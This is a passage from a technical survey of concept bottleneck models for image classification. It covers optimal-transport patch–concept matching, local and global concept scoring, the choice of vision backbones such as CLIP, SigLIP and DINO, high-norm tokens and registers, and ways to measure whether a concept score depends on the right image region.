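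Suppose a photograph of a bird with its wing hidden has two patches, a throat and a branch, and the concepts are "white throat" and "striped wing". The throat's cosines are 0.8 with "white throat" and 0.3 with "striped wing", and the branch's are 0.2 and 0.1. The costs are 0.2 and 0.7 for the throat and 0.8 and 0.9 for the branch. Each patch sends 0.5, each concept receives 0.5, and ε is 0.1.

| | Throat to "white throat" | Throat to "striped wing" | Branch to "white throat" | Branch to "striped wing" |
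|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting matrix | 0.1353 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| After scaling the rows | 0.497 | 0.003 | 0.366 | 0.134 |
| After scaling the columns | 0.288 | 0.012 | 0.212 | 0.488 |
| Final assignment | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.440 |

The iterations correctly assign "white throat" to the throat, but they also assign "striped wing" to the branch. The branch matches "striped wing" less well than the throat does, and it matches "white throat" better than it matches "striped wing". The iterations still pair the branch with "striped wing" because most of what the throat can send already goes to "white throat".

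A softmax over patches with temperature ε would compute each concept's weights separately. The throat patch would get a weight of 0.998 for "white throat" and 0.88 for "striped wing". This softmax fixes only the column totals, one per concept, while the Concept Transformer's softmax over concepts fixes only the row totals, one per patch. Transport fixes both, so giving a patch more weight for one concept leaves less for that concept's other patches and for the patch's other concepts. Slot attention applies the same two normalisations once per round instead of repeating them until both totals hold.

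This competition can stop several concepts from all being assigned to the most conspicuous patch. But each concept's column still has a fixed total, as with a softmax over patches, so the total can't be used to tell whether the concept is present.

### Priors, projections and the score

Xie and colleagues set θ to the softmax of a saliency map, rather than using equal amounts for both θ and γ. The map is the dot product of DINOv2's global embedding with each patch token, so patches that resemble the image as a whole, usually those on the main object, can send more. If the throat sends 0.9 and the branch 0.1 in the example, the throat provides 0.402 of the 0.5 that "striped wing" receives, and the branch provides 0.098. This prior moves the hidden wing's share from the background to the bird, but "striped wing" still receives 0.5.

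The other prior is meant to separate concepts that usually occur together. For each concept, Xie and colleagues add up how often every other concept accompanies it in the training labels, take a softmax of these sums and subtract it from 1. The results must then be rescaled to add up to 1, a step the published formula omits. Because the softmax values add up to 1, at most one concept can end up with less than half the share of an unpenalized concept. The prior can therefore do little to separate a large group of concepts that all occur together.

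Two more losses help train the adapters. DINOv2's tokens for different parts of one object are very similar, which helps to outline a bird but not to tell its throat from its belly. The visual orthogonal projection loss therefore penalises the cosine similarity between pairs of adapted patch tokens, with more weight on salient patches. A textual version does the same for pairs of concepts. On CUB, these losses have weights of 0.15 and 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the concept loss.

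The published formula for the concept score is

s_k = σ(1 − minᵢ q_{i,k} d_{i,k}).

The minimum is meant to find the patch closest to the concept, but a product can also be small because the patch sends almost nothing to the concept. In the first example, the smallest product for "white throat" comes from the branch (0.060 × 0.8 = 0.048), not the throat (0.440 × 0.2 = 0.088). DOT-CBM uses 324 patches per image, so the smallest product can't exceed 2/324 and every score would round to 0.73. A model with such scores couldn't fit yes-or-no labels, so the code behind the results probably uses a different formula.

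DOT-CBM takes its heatmaps directly from the columns of Q. To test them, Xie and colleagues drew a box around the patches with values above 60% of a map's maximum and counted the box as correct if its IoU with the annotated part was at least 0.5. The average precision on CUB was 53.5%, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier model, CoopCBM, and 27.0% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The earlier models' maps came from Grad-CAM, so part of the difference may come from how the maps were made.

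The ablations compare versions of DOT-CBM by their average IoU with the annotated parts on CUB:

| Version | Average IoU |
|---|---|
| Dot products instead of transport | 0.41 |
| Transport with equal amounts | 0.49 |
| Transport with both priors | 0.61 |
| Dot products with the projection losses | 0.58 |
| Full model | 0.66 |

Transport alone helps less than the priors or the projection losses. The fourth row may not be a separate experiment, because its class accuracies match CoopCBM's to two decimals on all four datasets.

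Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *Bridging Vision and Language Concepts through Optimal Transport Semantic Flow* that strict totals push background patches into arbitrary matches and force some of the assignment onto absent concepts, as in the two-patch example. Their model, OTF-CBM, uses unbalanced transport, which replaces the two equalities with penalties for deviating from them. The assignment can then leave most of the branch unused and give "striped wing" very little. They also group similar patches before matching and learn the transport costs from annotated parts.

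On CUB, adding balanced transport to an ordinary concept bottleneck model raised accuracy from 78.3% to 80.3%. Unbalanced transport, with the grouping and an extra penalty for background patches, raised it to 84.3%. In the full model, the transport assignment only provides examples for training a network to predict the direction from a group of patches to its concept's vector. Each concept's score measures how closely the predicted direction matches the actual direction to that concept.

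### Joining the map to the global embedding

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), short for a concept bottleneck model with semantic locality, combines local maps with global scores. A 1×1 convolution turns the patch tokens into one map per concept. The model also compares the class token with each concept's vector, much as a global concept predictor does. A cross-attention layer, in which one set of vectors queries another, then merges the maps and these global similarities into the final concept scores.

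A linear label predictor uses the scores to predict the class, and a weighted sum of the concept maps gives a heatmap for each class. But neither the concept maps nor the class heatmaps fully explain the prediction, because the scores also depend on the class token. If the class token encodes the species, "white throat" can score highly regardless of what its map shows.

Besides the class and concept losses, SL-CBM uses an entropy loss. It takes a softmax over the concepts at each patch and is lower when the resulting probabilities are concentrated on a few concepts. This discourages a patch from scoring high in every concept's map. When the weight of this loss was too high, the maps became so sparse that performance fell sharply.

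The main tests use RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with masks for 18 attributes such as "horn" and "tail". Concept accuracy here is the share of an image's k true concepts that are among its k highest-scoring concepts. SL-CBM reached 90.16% concept accuracy and 99.11% class accuracy. CSS, an earlier model with the same type of CLIP backbone, reached 85.69% and 98.68%.

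SL-CBM's concept maps had a lower IoU with the masks than the maps Grad-CAM produced for CSS (16.21% against 17.13%), but a higher compact IoU (44.57% against 39.32%). Compact IoU divides the overlap by the area of the map alone instead of the combined area of map and mask, so a map can score well even if it misses most of the part. Suppose a horn covers ten patches. A map of four patches, all on the horn, has an IoU of 0.4 and a compact IoU of 1. A map that covers the whole horn and ten other patches scores 0.5 on both. SL-CBM's maps apparently stray less from the part but also cover less of it. This supports a weaker conclusion than Zhang and colleagues' claim that their model is better at locality overall.

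On CUB, with a ResNet-18 backbone, SL-CBM reached 83.7% concept accuracy and 60.9% class accuracy, compared with 69.4% and 58.9% for Post-hoc CBM with the same backbone. Replacing predicted concepts with true ones reduced SL-CBM's class errors but made both earlier models worse, so SL-CBM's scores seem to match their named concepts more closely.

### A local loss for an average-pooled score

Jeon and colleagues leave the scoring formula alone. Their model, LCBM, averages the features of a ResNet-50 and applies a linear head, exactly like a global concept predictor. The patch-by-concept matrix appears only during training, where it is supposed to make each score depend on the right region:

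1. Cut the image into 49 overlapping crops, one for each position of the backbone's 7 by 7 grid. For CUB, each crop is 56 pixels wide. Compute CLIP's similarity between every crop and every concept.
2. Give each concept a learned vector called a prototype, and compute its cosine similarity with the backbone's feature at each position.
3. At each position, keep the seven concepts that CLIP ranks highest. Average their prototypes, weighted by a softmax of the similarities from step 2, and predict the class from the result. This auxiliary task encourages prototypes to resemble the features they help to classify.
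4. Of those seven, keep the three concepts with the highest prototype similarity at each position, and suppress the rest. The result is a target map for each concept.
5. Compute how much each position contributes to the concept's actual score, and train the model to bring these contributions closer to the target map.

For an average-pooled linear score, position i contributes w_k · pᵢ / N. The fifth step shapes the map of these contributions, which a plain linear head leaves unconstrained. The loss for this step is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The model first applies a softmax over positions to both inputs of the divergence.

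Adding the same amount to a concept's contribution at every position changes the concept's score but not the softmax over positions. The locality loss can therefore teach the model where to look for a white throat without teaching it to detect whether one is present. LCBM also has no separate concept loss, so the overall level of each score depends on the class loss.

In practice, the scores fit the images fairly well. Jeon and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the ten concepts that contributed most to each prediction were visible, and on CUB it marked 76.6% of them as visible. The figure was 68.2% for VLG-CBM, which trains on concept labels from an object detector, and 44.7% for Label-free CBM. However, they instructed GPT-4o not to be strict and to accept a concept when unsure.

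For the localisation tests, Jeon and colleagues marked the parts in 300 CUB images and used Grad-CAM to highlight the region behind each concept. Inclusion is the share of concepts whose highlighted region contains the marked point. Coverage is the share of the part's box that the region covers. In the deletion test, they blacked out the box and measured how much of the concept's post-sigmoid score remained.

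| CUB | Class accuracy | Inclusion | IoU | Coverage | Score left after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 73.23% | 65.34% | 28.33% | 37.62% | 87.17% |
| VLG-CBM | 76.54% | 53.81% | 22.71% | 30.63% | 90.36% |
| LCBM | 75.24% | 72.44% | 29.74% | 51.17% | 79.25% |

LCBM's accuracy is 1.3 points lower than VLG-CBM's, but its inclusion is almost 19 points higher. Its IoU, however, is barely higher than Label-free CBM's. If the averages described a typical image, an IoU of 29.74% and a coverage of 51.17% would make the highlighted region about 1.2 times as large as the part's box. The same calculation gives a ratio of 0.7 for Label-free CBM. LCBM's regions may therefore contain more of the marked points partly because they are larger.

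Grad-CAM also gives LCBM an advantage. Yan and colleagues show that Grad-CAM reduces to the positive part of w_k · pᵢ for an average-pooled linear score. Inclusion therefore tests LCBM on nearly the same map that its locality loss trains.

The deletion test is more informative because it changes the image and measures the score itself. LCBM's scores fell the most on all four datasets, but on CUB about four fifths of the average score remained after a black box covered the part. On photographs of skin disease, where the box covered the lesion itself, 65.8% remained. The test has no control in which the black box covers something else, so the box itself may cause some of the drop.

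It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the locality loss, because LCBM trains its whole backbone, while the two models it is compared with train linear layers on a frozen one. The ablations vary the size of the crops and the number of concepts kept at each position but don't remove the loss. Shrinking the crops to 32 pixels lowered coverage from about 51% to 44%, probably because CLIP is less accurate on such small pieces.

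For most concepts, the position most similar to the prototype lay inside the part's box. The reverse check gave weaker support for the prototypes. Jeon and colleagues took the ten prototypes most similar to each marked point, and at least one was for the right part at 66.5% of points. This is not far above chance, since ten random concepts would include the right part 58% of the time if the concepts were divided equally among the 12 parts they cover.

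### Crops and segments as larger regions

*Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos) cuts each image into 16 pieces, enlarges each piece to CLIP's input size and compares it with the concepts. The resulting scores are more strictly local than scores from patch tokens, which can contain information from the whole image. Because CLIP processes each piece separately, a piece that shows only a branch provides no evidence about the throat of a bird elsewhere in the image.

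The model uses the resulting matrix to compute class scores for each piece, then takes the maximum for each class. It doesn't reduce the matrix to one score per concept, so "white throat" can count towards one species from one piece and another species from a different piece.

On CUB, using patches alone gave 39.1% accuracy, or 59.6% when the model also learned which concepts to switch off. Accuracy reached 73.2% when the whole image helped determine which concepts were allowed. The whole-image concepts are species names, so the model first estimates which species are likely and then allows the attributes that belong to them.

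*DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2025) uses image regions to define concepts, not to score them. A segmentation or detection model finds regions in the training images, CLIP embeds a crop of each, and a clustering algorithm sorts the embeddings into 2,048 groups. The centre c_k of each group is a concept, named after the English word with the closest CLIP embedding. To score a concept, DCBM projects the whole-image embedding onto c_k, as Post-hoc CBM does with its concept vectors, so it produces no patch-by-concept map.

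DCBM reached 82.4% on CUB with a large CLIP backbone, compared with 85.7% for a linear classifier on the same features. To test whether its concepts could be located afterwards, Prasse and colleagues placed a test image in a 2 by 2 grid with three others and applied Grad-CAM to its five most important concepts. On average, 34% of the highlighting fell on the right image for CUB and 65% for Places365 (chance would give 25%). They attribute the low figure for birds to parts that many species share, such as similar beaks.

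*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested DCBM, SALF-CBM and three other models that need no concept labels, checking whether the regions highlighted for one concept looked alike across images. Models built on sparse autoencoders, which describe an embedding with a few active features from a large learned set, did better.

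## What the pretrained backbone supplies

Linear heads, concept queries and patch-by-concept maps all start from features the backbone computes. To score "white throat" from patch tokens, a model needs tokens that describe the throat itself, a concept vector that matches them, and a grid fine enough to give the throat its own tokens.

The grid is the easiest of these to change. *REDI* (2026) gives the usual count of 196 patches for DINOv3. A throat that covers four of those patches is the size of one cell in the 7 by 7 grids of BotCL, SALF-CBM and LCBM. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) uses a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 frozen DINOv3 tokens, where the same throat would cover about 21 tokens.

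Self-attention over a grid of that size requires about 27 times as many comparisons, and the backbone has to work at the higher resolution. Siméoni and colleagues trained DINOv3 mostly on crops 256 pixels wide, then added 10,000 iterations with crops of up to 768 pixels. After that, its feature maps remained stable even on images more than 4,000 pixels wide.

### Local evidence inside CLIP

CLIP's global embedding doesn't depend on the patch tokens that the last layer outputs, so CLIP's loss doesn't train the output token at a dog's position to match the text vector for "dog".

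In *TraceCLIP*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how well CLIP's patch tokens locate named objects in COCO, a set of everyday photographs with a box around each object. They projected the final patch tokens into the space that CLIP's images and texts share, then found the patch that best matched the name of each object's category. With a ViT-B/16 backbone, that patch lay inside the object's box only 19.9% of the time. On average, patches outside the box matched the name slightly better than patches inside it.

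An earlier step in the computation gave much better results. In the last attention layer, the class token receives a weighted sum of vectors from all tokens. As in Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition, patch i contributes

Cᵢ = Σ_h P W_h (α_{h,i} v_{h,i}),

where α_{h,i} is again the class token's attention weight on patch i in head h, v_{h,i} is the patch's value vector, and W_h and P are fixed matrices. Instead of reducing Cᵢ to a share of one text's score, Liu and colleagues use the whole vector as the patch's feature. Its dot product with each concept's text vector then fills a patch-by-concept matrix without any training.

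The table compares this feature with others from the last layer. For region accuracy, Liu and colleagues averaged the features inside an object's box and checked whether the closest category name was correct. Pointing accuracy is the share of objects for which the best-matching patch lay inside the box.

| Patch feature | Region accuracy, ViT-B/16 | Pointing accuracy, ViT-B/16 | Region accuracy, ViT-L/14 | Pointing accuracy, ViT-L/14 |
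|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final patch token | 11.3% | 19.9% | 8.7% | 14.0% |
| Value vector | 8.4% | 21.8% | 7.4% | 26.4% |
| Attention output | 35.7% | 48.9% | 37.9% | 55.5% |
| Attention output plus earlier state | 15.1% | 19.2% | 9.9% | 13.8% |
| Contribution to class token | 43.1% | 65.7% | 47.1% | 68.9% |

The third and fourth rows show where the final tokens lose their match with text. A transformer layer adds its attention output to the token's earlier state, which matches text poorly. The small network that follows isn't the main cause, because replacing its output with an average over all patches barely changed the results.

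The value vectors and the contributions differ mainly in the attention weights. Each head has its own weight for each patch, so the weights can change the direction of the combined vector as well as its length. Some of the gain in pointing accuracy may come from the class token giving the main object large weights regardless of the text. Those large weights can't easily explain the gain in region accuracy, because that test supplies the box and uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length.

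*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in image generators, where the outputs of attention layers located named objects more precisely than the attention weights between text and image did.

Contributions alone still give patchy maps. Their average IoU across five segmentation datasets was 25.6%, compared with 11.9% for the final patch tokens and 39.8% for the full TraceCLIP method. TraceCLIP uses the contributions to estimate object boundaries, then averages value vectors over similar patches while limiting the averaging across those boundaries. Averaging over similar patches without the boundaries already gave 37.5%, so it accounts for most of the improvement over contributions alone.

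These tests cover whole objects, not parts or their colours. CHILI also builds its concept scores from patch contributions, and on CUB those scores barely distinguished birds with a visible part from birds without one. TraceCLIP's maps might therefore locate the sparrow but not its throat.

### How global information enters a patch token

Ignoring normalisation, an attention layer changes the state xᵢ of patch i to

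xᵢ + Σ_h Σⱼ W_h (α_{h,i,j} v_{h,j}),

where j runs over all tokens, so information from the whole image can reach a patch token in a single layer. Convolutional networks can prevent this by limiting how much of the image each feature depends on. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) uses one such network, BagNet-33, whose features each depend on a square just 33 pixels wide.

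Vision transformers mix substantial information between patches. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on one randomly chosen patch token from each image. With ordinary DINOv2 tokens, it classified 65.8% of ImageNet images correctly, which would be impossible from a random square of 14 by 14 pixels. On CUB, it reached 18.6%, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

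A few patch tokens contain far more information about the whole image than the rest. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of patch tokens had a norm, or length, above 150, while most were below 100. These high-norm tokens usually appeared where a patch looked like its neighbours, as in a plain stretch of sky. They had lost much of their local content. A linear model could recover their position 22.8% of the time, compared with 41.7% for ordinary tokens. But a single high-norm token was enough to identify the species in 84.9% of CUB images, close to the 91.3% achieved with the class token.

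Darcet and colleagues concluded that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. In DINOv2, these high-norm tokens appeared only in the three largest models, and only after a third of the training. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, also has them, but the original DINO does not.

High-norm tokens that encode the species are a serious problem for a concept bottleneck model trained on CUB's species-level labels. A "white throat" query could give most of its weight to such a token in the sky and predict the label correctly from the species information there. With max pooling over dot products, the token could also determine the scores of many unrelated concepts, because a token with ten times the norm of the others has a dot product ten times as large with a concept vector at the same angle. Cosine similarity removes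 the effect of the norm, but the token still contains the species information.

### What registers changed

Darcet and colleagues addressed this problem by adding a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarding them at the end. The network could then store global information in the registers instead of in the patches. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, but they used four in most experiments.

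The high-norm patch tokens disappeared, and with DINOv2, a linear layer's IoU on the segmentation dataset ADE20K rose from 46.6% to 47.9%. DINOv2 features improved much more for LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing patch tokens. Its success rate on the VOC 2007 photographs rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 but fell slightly with OpenCLIP, from 38.8% to 37.1%. Removing high-norm tokens therefore doesn't always make local features more useful.

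Adding registers this way requires retraining the backbone. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, avoided this by tracing the high norms in OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons in one layer. They append a blank token to the input, copy each of these neurons' highest activation to it, and set the neurons to zero everywhere else. The blank token then takes over the role of the high-norm patches. Switching the neurons off without adding the token lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, which suggests that the network depends on the stored information.

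This method raised DINOv2's IoU on ADE20K from 48.2% to 49.1%, the same as with trained registers, but raised OpenCLIP's only from 40.2% to 40.3%. A concept bottleneck model with a frozen backbone could also use it, since it changes no weights.

Registers don't make the remaining tokens purely local. Siméoni and colleagues found that even with registers and stable norms, DINOv3's patch tokens became more similar to the class token as training continued. After about 200,000 iterations, segmentation got worse while image classification kept improving. Gram anchoring, their remedy, uses the loss

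L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²,

where the rows of X_S are the current patch tokens, scaled to length 1, and those of X_G come from an earlier state of the network. The two products contain the cosine similarities between all pairs of patches, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between them. If every token acquired the same global component, the similarities would rise and so would the loss. Rotating all the tokens together would change nothing. With anchoring, the IoU on ADE20K rose from 50.3% to 55.7%, while ImageNet accuracy slipped from 88.2% to 88.0%.

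*The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that keeping the relations between patches doesn't guarantee that each token still describes its own pixels. In a base-sized transformer, one form of anchoring made it much easier to match corresponding patches between views of an image, but had only small and mixed effects on how well a model could recover the patches' appearance. A throat token might therefore be easy to recognise as a throat but contain little information about whether the throat is white.

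### Naming what DINO has learned

A concept bottleneck model can connect the spatial features of DINOv2 and DINOv3 to names in three ways.

The first is to learn the concepts from labels, as DOT-CBM does with DINOv2 and the part-factorised model does with DINOv3.

The second is to train a text encoder for the backbone. Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024), in *DINOv2 Meets Text*, did this with a method called dino.txt. They kept DINOv2 frozen, placed two trainable transformer layers on top and trained a new text encoder to match images with their captions. The image's vector joins the class token z to the average patch token. If t_z and t_p are the two halves of a text's vector, the dot product is

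z · t_z + (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ · t_p.

The second term has an exact map over the image, but the first is a global score, like the one in SALF-CBM's transformer version. The two new layers also mix information between the patches again. *dinov3.seg* (2026) uses the DINOv3 version of this method for segmentation.

The third way is to find concepts in the visual features first and then name them with another model. *DisParQ* (2026) learns part concepts without text, then names them with CLIP-DINOiser, a version of CLIP that produces text-aligned features for each patch. An error in CLIP-DINOiser can therefore give a well-localised concept the wrong name. *CFM* (2026) also learns spatial concepts and names them automatically, but its backbone is already aligned with language.

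### Backbones that match patches with text

SigLIP, Google's successor to CLIP, computes its global embedding by using a learned query to pool the tokens after the last transformer layer (*No Hard Negatives Required*, 2026). Unlike in CLIP, the final patch tokens therefore contribute directly to the vector that the model compares with text. However, SigLIP uses the same query for every text, so the loss still gives no separate target for the throat.

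*CI-CBM* (2026), a concept bottleneck model that learns new classes over time, gets its concept targets by comparing images with text. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP for this step raised class accuracy and most measures of how well the scores matched their concepts. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) changed the training further and reports large improvements in localisation and dense prediction.

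SigLIP 2's patches still match text less well than those of some other backbones. In *TIPSv2*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled each patch with the class name whose text vector was closest. On ADE20K's 150 classes, SigLIP 2 reached an IoU of 15.6%, the dino.txt version of DINOv2 reached 20.6%, and TIPSv2 reached 24.7%. The dino.txt result comes from a slower procedure with overlapping windows, which usually raises scores. With that procedure, TIPSv2 reached 25.1% and DINOv3's text-aligned version reached 24.7%.

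Cao and colleagues also found that a larger model can be much worse at this task. The largest model in the original TIPS family scored only 2.6% on ADE20K, while a smaller student trained to copy it scored 20.8%. The large model's patch-level training loss applied only to patches hidden from the network, so the visible tokens could contain anything that helped reconstruct the hidden ones. The student had to copy the large model's features at every patch.

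TIPSv2 applies the loss to all patches from the start. In a shorter test run, this change raised the ADE20K score from 3.5% to 17.6%. Adding the same loss to an ordinary CLIP model raised its score on another segmentation dataset from 4.3% to 22.9%. CLIP's weak match between patches and text is thus a result of how OpenAI trained it, and models that learn from captions can avoid it.

### A few tokens with most of the signal

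Even when some patch tokens match a concept, many others on the same object match it only weakly. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein et al., 2025) scored each token by its dot product with a concept vector, then compared tokens on the concept with tokens from images without it. In its main example, a set of images labelled by material and surface, at most about 40% of tokens on a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it, but most images with the concept had at least one token that did.

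They explain this with a simplified attention head that both responds to a concept and writes it back into the tokens. If token i has score sᵢ, the next layer gives it

sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(γ sᵢ sₘ),

where λ and γ are positive constants. A high-scoring token gives more of its attention to other high-scoring tokens, so its own score grows faster.

Suppose that λ and γ are both 1 and that, of 100 patches, one scores 2, one scores 1 and the rest score 0. After one layer, the scores are about 2.73, 1.16 and 0.03. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.57, while the gap between the second and the rest has grown only to 1.13. After many layers, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences between high scores shrink again, but Goldberg and colleagues argue that real networks are too shallow for this to erase the effect.

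The highest-scoring token in each image determined whether a concept was counted as present. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a language model that accepts images.

| Dataset | Class token | Average over tokens | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Pascal | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

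Detection worked best when the threshold was so high that only the top 5–10% of tokens on the concept passed. Lower thresholds let in too many tokens from images without the concept. The threshold made little difference for concepts found by sparse autoencoders, perhaps because the autoencoders' training already makes most activations zero.

These results favour max pooling or sharp attention over equal weights, provided that high-norm tokens don't interfere. They also suggest that the best tokens for covering an entire part in a heatmap may differ from the best tokens for detecting that part reliably. The method still needs labelled images to set a threshold for each concept. The theory explains how differences between tokens grow, but not why some tokens on the same throat start with higher scores than others.

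### Names for local features

*Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026) treats the global embedding and the patch tokens as separate sources of concepts. It trains one sparse autoencoder on each, then learns a sparse matrix that approximates every global feature as a combination of averaged local features. For example, a global feature for "bird" might connect to local features for heads, wings and tails.

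The label predictor uses only the global features, while the local features help explain its predictions. The matrix reproduces only about 80% of the variance in the global features.

The local features have no names at first. CLIP-Dissect, a common naming method, compares a feature's response to each image with CLIP's similarity between that image and each word in a list. A feature that responds to license plates may get the name "car", because photographs of license plates usually show cars. Benou and Riklin Raviv instead compare the feature's activation at each patch with CLIP-DINOiser's text similarities at the same patch.

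A test of naming alone used hand-drawn masks of 40 object parts as if each were a perfect local feature. CLIP-Dissect named 37.5% of the parts correctly and gave 27.5% the name of the whole object. The patch-level method named 45% correctly and gave 20% the whole object's name. This is only three more correct names out of 40, so the license-plate problem is smaller but far from solved.

They also compared backbones on a dataset of object parts. The learned concepts scored 49.1 for locality with CLIP and 49.3 with DINOv2 (higher is better). DINOv2's concepts responded more consistently to the same parts across images, scoring 26.6 compared with 21.8 for CLIP. The small gap in locality fits TraceCLIP's results. CLIP's tokens evidently contain usable local information, even though their final states are hard to match with text.

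### Choosing a backbone

Any of these backbones can support linear heads, concept queries or patch-by-concept maps when concept labels are available. The table shows what each backbone offers without concept labels. The two middle columns give the IoU on ADE20K, first with a linear layer trained on patch labels and then with text vectors alone. Small gaps mean little because model sizes and test procedures differ.

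| Backbone | Text alignment | Patch quality, trained layer | Patch quality, text alone | Scoring without concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Global embedding | 39.0% | 1.2%, or 18.1% with TraceCLIP | Global cosine; patch maps from contributions |
| SigLIP 2 | Global embedding, with some local training | 45.4% | 15.6% | Global cosine; rough patch maps |
| DINOv2 | Only through dino.txt | 49.5% | 20.6% with dino.txt | Global scores and patch maps with dino.txt; otherwise targets or names from a second model |
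| DINOv3 | Only through its added text encoder | 54.9% | 24.7% with the text encoder | Same as DINOv2 |
| TIPSv2 | Global embedding and patches | 51.4% | 24.7% | Global cosine; direct patch maps |

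## Locality: whether a score depends on the right part of the image

When a backbone produces detailed patch tokens, a concept predictor can compute "white throat" from the throat, but the scoring formulas don't guarantee that it will. Testing this requires defining which pixels are the right ones. Raman and colleagues define the local region of concept k in image x, written L_k(x), as a minimal set of input features (pixels, for a photograph) that fully predicts the concept's value. A concept predictor respects locality if changing pixels outside L_k(x) doesn't change the score s_k.

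### Which pixels belong to the region

A concept's local region is better defined as the pixels that affect whether the concept is present than as any pixels that predict it. Taken literally, Raman and colleagues' definition allows the predictive reading, but they can't intend it, because they also say that pixels outside the region have no effect on whether the concept is truly present. Suppose that in some collection of photographs every bird with a white throat also has a striped wing, and no other bird does. The wing's pixels then predict "white throat" perfectly, but painting over the wing wouldn't change the colour of the throat. A "white throat" score that falls when someone paints over the wing therefore isn't local, however accurate it is on that collection.

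A hidden part is a harder case. If a branch covers a sparrow's tail, no pixel shows the tail's colour, so the local region is empty. A local predictor would have to give every photograph with a hidden tail the same uninformative score for "brown tail". But the usual CUB labels assign each species' tail colour to all of its photographs, even those where the tail is hidden, so the concept loss penalises a predictor for being local.

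For a concept such as "small bird", the relevant region is the whole image. Nothing lies outside it, so every predictor passes a locality test, including one that recognises the species and looks up its size. Raman and colleagues reasonably leave such concepts out of their study, but this means that locality can't help to judge the scores for size and overall shape.

### Accuracy, heatmaps and leakage

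High concept accuracy doesn't imply locality, because a model that recognises the species can infer all the usual species-level labels from it. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* compared these labels with the workers' original annotations of each photograph and found that the two agreed on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A predictor that followed the annotations exactly would score about 82%, while an ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 94.8%. Some of the disagreement comes from workers' mistakes, but a model probably could not score so far above 82% without using the species.

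A heatmap that highlights the right part is also weak evidence that the score depends on it. In early work, the failure was easy to see in saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influenced a score. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and that those for "leg colour" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) reports a subtler problem, which is that concepts with similar scores often had similar maps. A map for "striped breast" could therefore look convincing even when the map for bill length was nearly the same. The same group's *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) cautions that the early failures came from a dataset that gives every image of a class the same concept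 labels. Models trained on per-image labels might do better.

Results also depend on the method used to compute the attribution map. On CUB, Alshami and colleagues measured how much of a concept's positive attribution fell inside the annotated region. For the same ordinary concept bottleneck model, the share was 28% with Grad-CAM, 65% with Guided Grad-CAM, and 22% with a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient. The ranking of the six models they compared also changed with the method.

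Concept leakage is a separate problem from locality because it concerns what information a score contains, not which pixels it came from. A yes-or-no score for "white throat" that is always correct contains nothing beyond the concept, even if the network infers it from the wing. A score that depends only on the throat can still leak if its exact value encodes a shade that only one species has. Raman and colleagues compared networks with three and seven layers using two existing measures of whether concept scores contain information about other concepts. Both measures barely changed, although the networks differed greatly in locality.

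### Three ways to change the image

Raman and colleagues propose three measures of locality, all for scores expressed as probabilities. They call the most severe one locality leakage, which is unrelated to concept leakage despite the name. For concept k, it is

max |g_k(x′) − g_k(x)| over all x′ that match x on L_k(x).

A gradient-based search looks for the pixel values outside the region that change the score most. The score change it finds, averaged over concepts, is 0 for a perfectly local predictor and 1 if the search can always flip the score completely.

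The search can produce images unlike any photograph, so the second measure, locality intervention, takes x′ from the dataset. Here x′ can be any dataset image in which concept k has the same true value as in x. Locality intervention is the largest difference in score between x and any such x′.

The third measure is how much concept scores change when parts of the image are blacked out. Let M_j(x) be the image x with the region of concept j masked. Relevant masking is the average of |g_k(M_k(x)) − g_k(x)|, the change in a concept's score when its own region is masked. Irrelevant masking is the average of |g_k(M_j(x)) − g_k(x)| over concepts j whose regions don't overlap with k's. A local predictor should score high on relevant masking and near zero on irrelevant masking.

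Raman and colleagues drew images with up to eight fixed positions and placed a triangle or a square at each. The shapes were independent, so the shape at one position gave no information about the others. All the convolutional networks they trained for 50 epochs learned the concepts perfectly. But locality leakage was at least 0.4 for every network and above 0.9 for those with seven layers. It stayed close to 1 in seven-layer networks even when they held the number of parameters or the receptive field constant. Weight decay and adversarial training didn't bring it below about 0.6 without lowering accuracy.

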